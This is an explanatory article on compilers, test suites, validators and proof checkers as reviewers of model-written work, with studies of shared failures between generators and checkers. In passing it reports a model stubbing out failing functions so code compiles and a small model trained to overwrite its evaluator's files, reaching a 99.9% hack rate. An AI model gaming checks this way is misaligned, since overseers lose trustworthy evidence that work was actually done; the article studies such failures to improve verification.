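# Mechanical checks on AI output: tests, compilers, proof checkers and rule engines as independent reviewers

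## What a mechanical check is and where it sits in a pipeline

A mechanical check is a program, other than a learned model, that accepts or rejects a piece of work according to explicit rules. Compilers, the most familiar kind, reject source code that breaks the rules of its language. Schema validators reject structured data that breaks the rules of its format, for example when a date field is missing or doesn't hold a date. Test suites run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, proof checkers check each step of a formal proof, and rule engines compare a proposed action with a written policy. Programmers and logicians built these tools to catch human mistakes, but the tools now also check code, proofs and structured data that language models write in bulk and that no person may ever read in full. Here, *generator* means the model that produces the work, and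 *checker* means the program that judges it.

A 2026 port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used such a pipeline. Bun was written in the programming language Zig, and its author wanted it in Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Anthropic's model Claude translate all 1,448 Zig files. (Anthropic owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product.) None of the first draft worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them. The next check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. Each failing test went back to a copy of Claude with its error trace. Eleven days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six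 platforms, with no test skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged the port. Other copies of Claude had reviewed the code along the way, but the compiler and the tests determined when the port was finished. Sumner has since counted 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one.

### The four parts of a check

Every mechanical check has four parts. The *specification* states explicitly what an output must satisfy. For Bun, it consists of the rules of Rust and the expected results in the test files. The *output under review* is the translated code. The *decision procedure* compares the output with the specification and returns accept or reject. The *execution environment* is the machine, files and permissions used to run the check. The environment is easy to overlook, but it can fail. Some of Bun's tests spawn ten thousand processes or write gigabytes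 to disk, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had capped its memory and processor use.

A wrong output can pass a check because the specification is wrong. HumanEval, a set of short Python problems for scoring code-writing models, supplies a reference solution to each problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 11% of these solutions are wrong in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. A checker that takes its expected results from a faulty solution will pass a program that repeats the fault and reject a correct one.

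In other cases the specification is correct but incomplete. The Python plotting library seaborn once mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to two columns of data, x and y. That bug became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that runs tests on models' repairs of real bugs from GitHub. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the test covers only the case in which x and y both have missing values, and an incorrect patch from the agent IBM SWE-1.0 passed it. In a cruder case that Sumner encountered, Claude was told to get every module to compile and replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the functions' work.

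The decision procedure can itself have a bug. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. One of them accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* whenever |*a* − *r*| / |*r*| is at most 10⁻⁴, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16% does not reveal this threshold.

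Finally, someone or something can alter the environment in which the check runs. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, was trained against an evaluator whose files it could overwrite. The hack rate reached 99.9%, while the model solved 1.2% of the tasks on its first attempt. The original specification and decision procedure may have been flawless, but they were no longer the ones being run.

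### False passes, false rejects and what "sound" covers

A *false pass* is a wrong output that the check accepts, and a *false reject* is a correct output that it refuses. (Statisticians would call them false positives and false negatives.) Gupta and Joshi write r* for the verdict that the designer intends, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and r̃ for the verdict that the check returns. The two error rates are then

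P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0) for false passes, and P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1) for false rejects.

Both rates are conditional on r*, the intended verdict, which the checker's log doesn't record. Measuring either one requires another way to determine which outputs were correct.

Programs that compare mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which at least 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42 to 65% on general science questions. For one widely used configuration, Xin traced 93% of the wrongful rejections to whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end of the answer.

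Other false rejects occur when the checker enforces a requirement that the task never states. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. The article also describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better result. Whether this is a false reject depends on whose intention counts, since the airline might well want that solution to fail.

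A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates its specification. A sound checker can still produce false passes if the written specification is wrong or too weak to capture what the designer intended. The seaborn patch, for example, violated nothing that the test asserted. Soundness does not limit false rejects either, because a checker that rejects every output is sound. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) proposes that teams write down what a pass establishes for every check they run. In its table for generated code, a successful build is the "bare minimum", and passing unit tests means that the code is correct for the paths that the tests explicitly cover.

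The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work correctly for a pass to mean what it is supposed to mean. It usually includes more than the part people think of as the checker. In SWE-bench, it includes a parser that reads the test log to see which tests passed. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that this parser was defective and, in one task, read the message "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. After the parser and the records that depended on it were repaired, 64 patches that had counted as passes in one edition of the benchmark, and 79 in another, turned out to be incorrect.

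Bun's test runner is one of its own commands, so the program that reported passes and failures was part of the code Claude had just translated. Before the merge, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

Some designs deliberately keep the generator out of the trusted base. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a programming language with a model inside its compiler, the programmer writes a specification and the model fills in both the code and a proof that the code meets it. A conventional program, the Dafny verifier, then accepts or rejects the result. If the verifier and the ordinary compiler stages around it are correct, an unreliable model makes passes rarer but no less meaningful.

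### Deterministic, not a model, independent

Writers on AI pipelines often contrast "deterministic" checks with model judges, using that one word for three valuable properties that a check can have separately. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), for instance, ranks checks in five levels, with deterministic assertions at the top and model judges and human approval at the bottom.

A check is deterministic if the same output always gets the same verdict. A model judge is deterministic if its weights, prompt, software and hardware are fixed and it always picks the most probable next word. Even then, nobody has written down the rule it uses to decide, so nobody can look the rule up when a verdict seems odd.

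A fuzzer, by contrast, is a program that feeds randomly varied inputs to other software and detects crashes. Two runs may find different bugs, so the check is not deterministic, but it doesn't use a model. Sumner's team runs fuzzers continuously on every parser in Bun, and 100 billion executions have led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Independence concerns where a check comes from and who can interfere with it. Engineers of safety-critical systems considered this long before language models existed. The National Academies, writing about Space Shuttle software, took independence to mean that the verification team can work without interference or restraint, and assessed it along several dimensions, including technical and managerial ones. NASA's software handbook adds cost. These categories were meant for teams of people but apply fairly well to programs. A mechanical check's independence depends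 on whether the generator wrote the specification, whether the generator's developers trained it against the same check, and whether the generator can access the files and permissions the check runs with.

A test suite that the generator wrote for its own code is deterministic and contains no model, and it would sit on the top rung of the ladder. But if the generator misread the task, the tests are likely to contain the same mistake, and the code will pass them. Bun's suite was much more independent, because it existed before the port and had already been used to test another implementation. It still wasn't fully independent, since the runner was part of the translated code.

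### Five uses of a check

The same checker can do different jobs in a pipeline. It can filter output before release, as when Sumner held back the merge until the test suite passed on every platform.

A mechanical check can also supply *feedback for revision*. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline designed to move thousands of the financial data company's code repositories to newer build and packaging tools with the help of models. If a check fails, the pipeline calls the model again with the error messages, up to three times. The wording of those messages matters as much as the pass-or-fail result, because the model has to work from it.

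For *selection among candidates*, the generator produces several outputs, and the pipeline keeps one that passes or ranks them by how many checks they satisfy. When the verdict is used as a *training reward*, it becomes a 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model to make outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), which derives small checking programs from labelled examples of model output, names both uses along with feedback.

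The remaining use is as a *gate on an action*. Bloomberg's pipeline does not open a pull request (a proposal to change a team's code) when it finds dependencies it cannot resolve, or several packages in one repository. This kind of check determines whether the pipeline takes a step at all, and it has to run before the step has any effect.

The consequences of a checking error depend on where the check is used. A false reject during revision wastes an attempt. A false pass at a gate allows an action that may be hard to undo, and a false pass in training reinforces the behavior that produced the faulty output, which may make the same fault more frequent.

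### Why not simply ask a second model?

A second model is the easiest reviewer to add because it can read anything and needs no formal specification. But it may fail on the same cases as the first model, and things unrelated to correctness can sway its verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also report that, on a set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prefers compilers and tests because eloquence cannot change a test's result. But a model can still change the result if it can overwrite the test file.

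Bloomberg's engineers also had practical reasons to keep models out of validation. In an earlier campaign, they used a model to sort repositories into types, but stopped because it could classify the same package differently on different runs and failures were hard to debug. They later gave models more of the writing but none of the validation, because one missed error could harm hundreds of repositories. Mechanical evidence may also have helped persuade the teams that owned the code to accept changes. These teams merged 34.2% of pull requests in the C++ campaign, where the pipeline compiled and tested each project before opening a request, and 10.5% in the Python campaign, where the checks could not show that an application would run. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the checks, but note that the C++ projects were also more uniform and had an engineer to support reviews.

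Model review can still catch errors that mechanical checks miss. In Bun's port, a copy of Claude that saw only the changed code noticed that one function would free the same memory twice, even though the function had compiled without errors. *More with Less* (2026), a paper on translating scientific programs, compiled and ran each program and checked its output, then had a model review the results more strictly. Pass rates fell by 6.5% to 19.1%, depending on the system and the model. Presumably the mechanical check had wrongly passed some of the newly rejected programs, and the reviewer was wrong to reject others. Someone would have to read the disputed programs to tell which were which.

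## When a checker and a model fail on the same cases

A checker is useful only if it catches the errors that a particular model makes, and average error rates are a poor guide to whether it will. Suppose a model writes a wrong program for 5% of tasks, and a checker misses 5% of wrong programs on average. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25% of tasks with an undetected error. This is valid only if the tasks the model gets wrong are no harder for the checker than other tasks. If both fail on the same tasks, the true figure could be as high as 5%. A *coincident failure* occurs when the model makes an error and the checker misses it.

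### The Eckhardt-Lee model

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a probabilistic model of programs that fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to a pair consisting of a builder and a verifier, here the generator and the checker. Let x be one case, such as a programming task, drawn from the cases that the pipeline meets in use. Let b(x) be the probability that the generator errs on x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. The model assumes that once x is fixed, neither failure makes the other more likely, so an error escapes on x with probability b(x)t(x). Averaged over all cases, this becomes

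escape rate = E[b(X)t(X)] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

Multiplying the average rates gives E[b]E[t], and the covariance corrects this product. The covariance is positive if b and t tend to be high on the same cases, negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero if the two are unrelated or if either is the same on every case.

In an example with invented numbers, 10% of cases are hard, with b = t = 0.5, and 90% are easy, with b = t = 0.02. The generator errs on 6.8% of all cases (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02), and the checker's average miss rate is also 6.8%. If errors and misses were independent, 0.068 × 0.068, or 0.46%, of cases would end in an undetected error. The actual rate in this example is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0004, or 2.5%, about 5.5 times as high. Almost all of the undetected errors come from hard cases, so halving the checker's miss rate on easy cases hardly changes the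 total, while halving it on hard cases cuts the total to about 1.3%.

The generator and the checker in this example can fail on the same cases without having a common origin, because some cases are hard for both. Ghanem argues that a common origin makes shared failures more likely when both are models, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw probably also classifies that flaw as normal code and doesn't flag it.

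### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers first encountered this problem in *N-version programming*, a technique in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. With only two versions, each checks the other. The Airbus A310's flap controls worked this way, disconnecting when the two programs disagreed. The reliability calculations for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

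Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults. The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

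Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their separate failure counts if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Writing the programs at separate universities did not prevent shared faults either, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both.

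Some of these faults were errors of understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson offer several possible reasons. One, which they did not test, is that compilers and tests may remove the slips that only one programmer makes and leave the misconceptions that many share. If so, running more checks on a generator's output would improve it but make the remaining errors more alike.

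The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that application. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The count of 1,255 also differs from the number of errors that a comparison of two programs would miss, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, which a comparison would detect.

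In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run about once in ten billion runs. Confirming that rate would take far more than ten billion runs.

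### Forced diversity and organisational independence

Covariance can also lower a pipeline's escape rate. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that if developers are made to use different methods, their programs can in principle fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that b = 0.10 and t = 0.02 on half the cases, and b = 0.02 and t = 0.10 on the other half. Both averages are 6%, so independence predicts 0.36% escapes. The true rate is 0.2%, because the checker misses a smaller share of errors on the cases where the generator makes more of them. Two methods that look different may not have this property, so someone has to find a pair that does.

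Verification standards took a more administrative approach. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds, much as NASA's handbook does. Broadly, the reviewers should not have worked on the product, should not report to its developers, and should control their own budget. These conditions do not directly address b and t. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three and still license the same model, in which case they may have the same blind spots.

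### Shared mistakes among language models

Choosing a different model as reviewer is the obvious remedy, and recent measurements show how far it goes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement won't do, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions by chance alone. The measure therefore subtracts chance agreement:

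κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Choosing two different wrong options counts as disagreement. Chance agreement is the level that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

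Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to questions from a hard benchmark, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of that correlation could arise because better models resemble good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

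A separate analysis of 130 models found that mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The results are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. They give a reason not to treat a different vendor as proof of independence, but they don't show how much the mistakes of two current models overlap on code.

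A model that checks its own work is a more extreme pairing. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers also had each one judge the wrong answers of all six without being told who had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting its own errors were between 2.32 and 8.53 times the odds of accepting comparable errors from the others. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

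Hiding a model's earlier wrong answer from it did not solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues tried this, the model's new answer repeated or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases. Image questions may be unusually bad for self-checking, because looking for a lesion a second time is much the same task as looking for it the first time. Substituting a solution back into an equation, by contrast, is a different and easier task than solving it.

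### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Two groups have studied Knight and Leveson's question with programs that models wrote. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, covering five agent systems, 23 models, and Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight programs passed 200 random tests and were then tested on a million inputs.

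Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Among the rest, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Failures overlapped across agent systems and languages, the differences that were supposed to provide diversity. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different agent systems. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. All three sets lie within the same 429 inputs, so they must be almost the same.

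Most of this comes from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle it is much larger, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, against 10,469 for the worst single program. Those 419 failures remain because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct third. The study used one specification and one attempt per combination, and another run would give different counts.

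In a broader but shallower study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered 224 contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number is F₁F₂/T, so two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 failures on average. The overlap was significantly larger than expected in 65.9% of pairs, and in 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

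The chance formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the measured overlap comes from difficult tests and would appear even between unrelated models. For someone deciding whether to rely on a second program, the size of the overlap matters more than its source, and Nogueira and colleagues calculate how it affects reliability. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that share fell to 24%. Changing the language helped a little, but changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The best pairing of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% that its stronger model reached alone.

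Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Failure counts understate how similar such programs are.

Stronger models in the code study overlapped less with other models, whereas Goel and colleagues found that overlap grew with accuracy in their multiple-choice study. However, Goel and colleagues matched each model with others of similar accuracy, while the code study also compared strong models with weak ones. It is still unclear whether the best current models make the same mistakes in code.

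### Independence has to be judged by fault class

Compilers and proof checkers share no training data with the generator, but that alone does not make their failures independent of the generator's. Two faults from the 1986 experiment illustrate this. In one program, a function returned no value on one of its paths, and the Pascal compilers of the day accepted it. In another, the programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j]. A Rust compiler rejects every function of the first kind but accepts the wrong index, because y[i] and y[j] are both numbers and the types are correct.

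A sound type checker has t(x) = 0 for every type error and t(x) = 1 for every wrong formula. Because t is constant within each class, its covariance with b is exactly zero in both. The type checker is therefore independent of every generator, but this independence doesn't help with wrong formulas, since every error escapes. Ghanem writes of deterministic and formal tools in general: "Coverage, not independence, is their weakness." The circle mistake in the agents' programs is a practical example, since the faulty Rust programs had all compiled.

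Pooling the fault classes hides this. Say a generator makes 10 type errors and 90 formula errors. The type checker misses 90% of them. On a test collection with equal numbers of each it misses 50%, so it looks as if it shared the generator's blind spots, though it treats everyone's errors alike. What has changed is the mixture. (Training a generator against the checker can shift the mixture further, by removing only the errors that the checker catches.)

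A test suite lies between these extremes because it catches some wrong formulas and misses others. The 200 acceptance tests in the agent experiment were random and independent of the models. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing all 200, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the tests were nearly useless against that fault despite their independence. When the model that generates the program also writes the tests and carries its misreadings into them, the failures of the program and the tests covary again. The same problem may affect several implementations of one proof checker's core, since their developers work from the same rules.

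### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes to measure independence with a ratio:

ρ = escape rate / (generator's error rate × checker's miss rate).

The ratio ρ is the checker's miss rate on the generator's own errors divided by its miss rate on planted errors, which someone must create independently of the generator. To estimate ρ, one first runs the generator on a set of tasks and establishes by some trusted means which outputs are wrong. The share of these wrong outputs that the checker accepts is the escape rate. One then measures the checker's miss rate on the planted errors. In the illustration with hard and easy cases, the checker misses 37% of the generator's errors but only 6.8% of errors planted evenly across the cases, so ρ is about 5.5. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 is the favourable situation that Littlewood and Miller described.

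A checker with a ratio of 1 can still be useless. A check that accepts everything misses all of the generator's errors and all of the planted ones, so its ratio is exactly 1. A check that decides by coin toss also has a ratio of 1. For the generator in the illustration, which errs on 6.8% of cases, three checkers compare as follows.

| Checker | Average miss rate | ρ | Undetected errors, share of all cases |
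|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 1 | 6.8% |
| Accepts or rejects at random | 50% | 1 | 3.4% |
| Shares the generator's hard cases | 6.8% | 5.5 | 2.5% |

The checker with the worst ratio lets the fewest errors through. The ratio measures how misleading it would be to multiply the two average rates, so anyone choosing between checkers also needs the miss rate on the generator's own errors. The ratio does not include false rejects, so it would not show that the random check rejects half of all correct work.

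The ratio is also undefined when a checker misses none of the planted errors, as happens when a type checker is tested on type errors. And it depends on who plants the errors, because easily spotted ones shrink the denominator and raise ρ without any change in the checker. Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio with a confidence interval for each fault class, and measuring again whenever either party changes models. That could take a lot of work, since a generator that errs on 1% of tasks yields only about ten errors per thousand tasks, hardly enough for one class.

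### What is measured and what is conjecture

Ghanem reports no new experiment. The equation is mathematics, and the evidence that programs or models fail together comes from other studies, chiefly those by Knight and Leveson, Goel et al., Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. Those studies compare programs with programs or have models judge answers. Nobody has yet measured ρ for models that build, defend and attack the same software, the situation the paper addresses.

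The paper states four hypotheses and what would refute each. One is that ρ exceeds 1 when a generator and a learned checker share training data or ancestry, especially for errors of meaning. Another is that measured overlap in data and ancestry predicts ρ better than the vendor's name does. A third is that a human reviewer's errors follow the machine's more closely if the reviewer sees its verdict first. The last is that, at high volume, auditing a sample of bounded actions catches more errors than approving every action. The claim that mechanical tools do not share a model's blind spots is also inferred from how such tools work. The inference is strong for a compiler, but Ghanem's protocol lists deterministic checkers among the pairings still to be measured.

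The agents' common failures only partly support Ghanem's inference that the hardest errors lie in the specification, where only its human owner can decide what it should require. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity about how to compare angles, and they attribute many of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. But the circle mistake, which dominates their counts, violates a requirement that is clear enough. A few tests with long, flat triangles would have exposed it without any change to the specification.

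## Schema validators, compilers and type checkers

Schema validators, compilers and type checkers check an output without running it. They are fast, use little compute and are largely independent of the generator, but each detects only a few classes of fault. Some pipelines now also enforce the rules while the model generates the output, which changes what a pass means.

### A valid record that is false

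JSON is a text format for structured data, built from named fields, lists, strings, numbers and true-or-false values. A JSON Schema describes which data are acceptable. A validator first parses the text into a tree, and parsing fails if, say, a bracket is missing. It then checks each value in the tree against the keywords in the matching part of the schema. `type` tests whether a value is a string, a number and so on, `required` tests whether an object has certain fields, and `enum` compares a value with a list of permitted ones. The data pass if every test succeeds.

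Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, give models a text and ask whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. According to the text, Ashby is American and Ippolito is Italian. The schema requires a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, then a true-or-false answer and a string of reasoning. Suppose a model returns this record:

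```
{"directors": [
   {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
   {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "American"}],
 "are_same_nationality": true,
 "reasoning": "Both directors are American."}
```

The record passes because it has all the required fields with the right types, although Ippolito's nationality and the answer are both wrong. The validator has no access to the source text. It would even pass a record that called Ippolito Italian and answered "true", because this schema has no rule that links the answer to the nationalities. A few lines of code would catch that contradiction, but detecting the false nationality requires the source text.

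Validators can also be less strict than users expect. They allow extra fields unless the schema forbids them, and under the current standard they normally don't check whether a string declared as a date is a valid date unless someone turns that check on.

Records that satisfy a schema often contain wrong values. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4's records satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values matched the reference answers, and only 46.9% of the records matched completely. Some of the mismatches must be harmless, because "United States" counts as wrong if the reference is "American", and the scoring definition, taken literally, requires even the free-text reasoning to match word for word. The benchmark also comes from a company whose own model is among the 21 ranked.

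### How a compiler reaches a verdict

A compiler's front end checks a program before translating it. It splits the text into words and symbols, arranges them into a syntax tree according to the language's grammar, and links each name to its declaration. The type checker then works out the type of each expression and compares it with the type the surrounding code requires.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A function converts its input to a number and stores it as `num`, so `num` has the type `number`. CodeLlama 34B, a language model, then wrote `parseInt(num, 10)`. The type checker rejects this call because `parseInt` requires a string as its first argument. It accepts `parseInt(num.toString(), 10)`. It would also accept `parseInt("7", 10)`, which has the right types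 but ignores the input. Plain JavaScript would convert the number to a string and run the rejected call, so a type checker can reject programs that work.

Mündler and colleagues found that, on average, 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript written by models were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. TypeScript's checker misses some type errors. For example, when code reads past the end of an array of numbers, the checker by default treats the result as a number, although it is actually undefined.

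The Rust compiler also checks how a program uses memory. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then reads the reference. The compiler rejects the function because the message changes while the reference is still in use. The function compiles if it copies the header first. The compiler doesn't check whether the function deleted the right header.

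### Enforcing the rules during generation

A validator checks a finished output, while *constrained decoding* applies the rules as the model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. After `"are_same_nationality":`, for example, the model can write `true` or `false` but can't start a string.

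If L is the set of valid outputs, the program has to decide whether the text so far, s, belongs to the set of valid beginnings:

Lᵖ = {s | there is a continuation s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}.

Let L be the set of valid programs and Lᵖ the set of texts that can be extended into one. The empty text is in Lᵖ, each permitted token keeps the text there, and the model can stop only when the text is in L, so every finished output is valid. Ordinary compilers can't check partial texts this way unaided, because they reject unfinished programs.

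Because every finished output passes, a pass tells nothing about any particular one. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / P(pass).

If constrained decoding makes every record pass the validator, P(correct | pass) equals P(correct), so a pass is no evidence that a record is correct. A pass can be informative when records are validated after generation. Suppose 80% of a model's records are correct and valid, 10% are wrong and invalid, and 10% are wrong but valid. A pass then raises the probability that a record is correct from 80% to about 89%. Constrained decoding would make the invalid 10% valid too. Some of those records might then be correct, but the validator could no longer identify the wrong ones.

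Running a validator after constrained decoding is still worthwhile to test the decoder, because the model may reach its length limit in the middle of a record and the decoder may not enforce the whole schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected almost 10,000 real schemas for *JSONSchemaBench* and tested six decoding systems. On large schemas from GitHub, with 100 to 500 fields, a small Llama model produced valid output for 13% of schemas without constraints and for 41% with Guidance, the best of the systems. Guidance had accepted 60% of these schemas, so accepting a schema didn't guarantee valid output. OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of them, but its output for those was nearly always valid. Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar allowed invalid data at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in one.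 These results are from early 2025, and the systems have probably changed since.

### Does the format make answers worse?

Geng and colleagues found that constraints slightly improved accuracy. On school mathematics problems, they raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. In other experiments, accuracy fell sharply. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of a set of hard mathematics problems when its output had to be valid JSON, 9 points less than when it reasoned freely, though that difference was not statistically significant. It solved 34% with a long schema in the prompt, and 10% when the interface forced it to answer through a function call, which left no room for reasoning before the answer.

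These results are compatible if asking for the format does most of the harm and masking tokens does little. *The Format Tax* (2026) supports this explanation. Most open-weight models in that study lost accuracy when the prompt asked for structured output, whether or not a decoder enforced it, while recent closed models lost almost nothing. Letting a model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), constrained output was consistently more accurate than unconstrained output when both used the same prompt and format, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than free reasoning. For very small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a wrong answer in a valid schema is more worrying than invalid JSON, because the format takes up capacity that the model needs for the problem.

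### Type-constrained code

Enforcing types is harder than enforcing a schema, because the decoder must determine whether a half-written expression can still be completed to have the required type. Mündler and colleagues built such a decoder for part of TypeScript and tested six open-weight models on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the decoder removed 74.8% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax-only decoder would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%. Enforcing types increased median generation time by about 40% to 50%.

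Correctness, measured by unit tests, improved much less. The average relative gain was 3.5% for writing programs, 5.0% for translating them and 37.0% for repairing programs that hadn't compiled. With Gemma 2 27B, 26 programs needed the constraint to compile, and 17 of them were correct. The other nine were wrong, so the tests had to find errors that the compiler would otherwise have reported.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the comparison with the same decoder and models. Unconstrained generation produced significantly more correct programs in all but two configurations, where the difference was not significant. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies used the decoder. Mündler and colleagues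 applied it only to programs that had failed to compile, to imitate a tool that supports all of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues appear to have applied it to every program, including those that would have compiled anyway.

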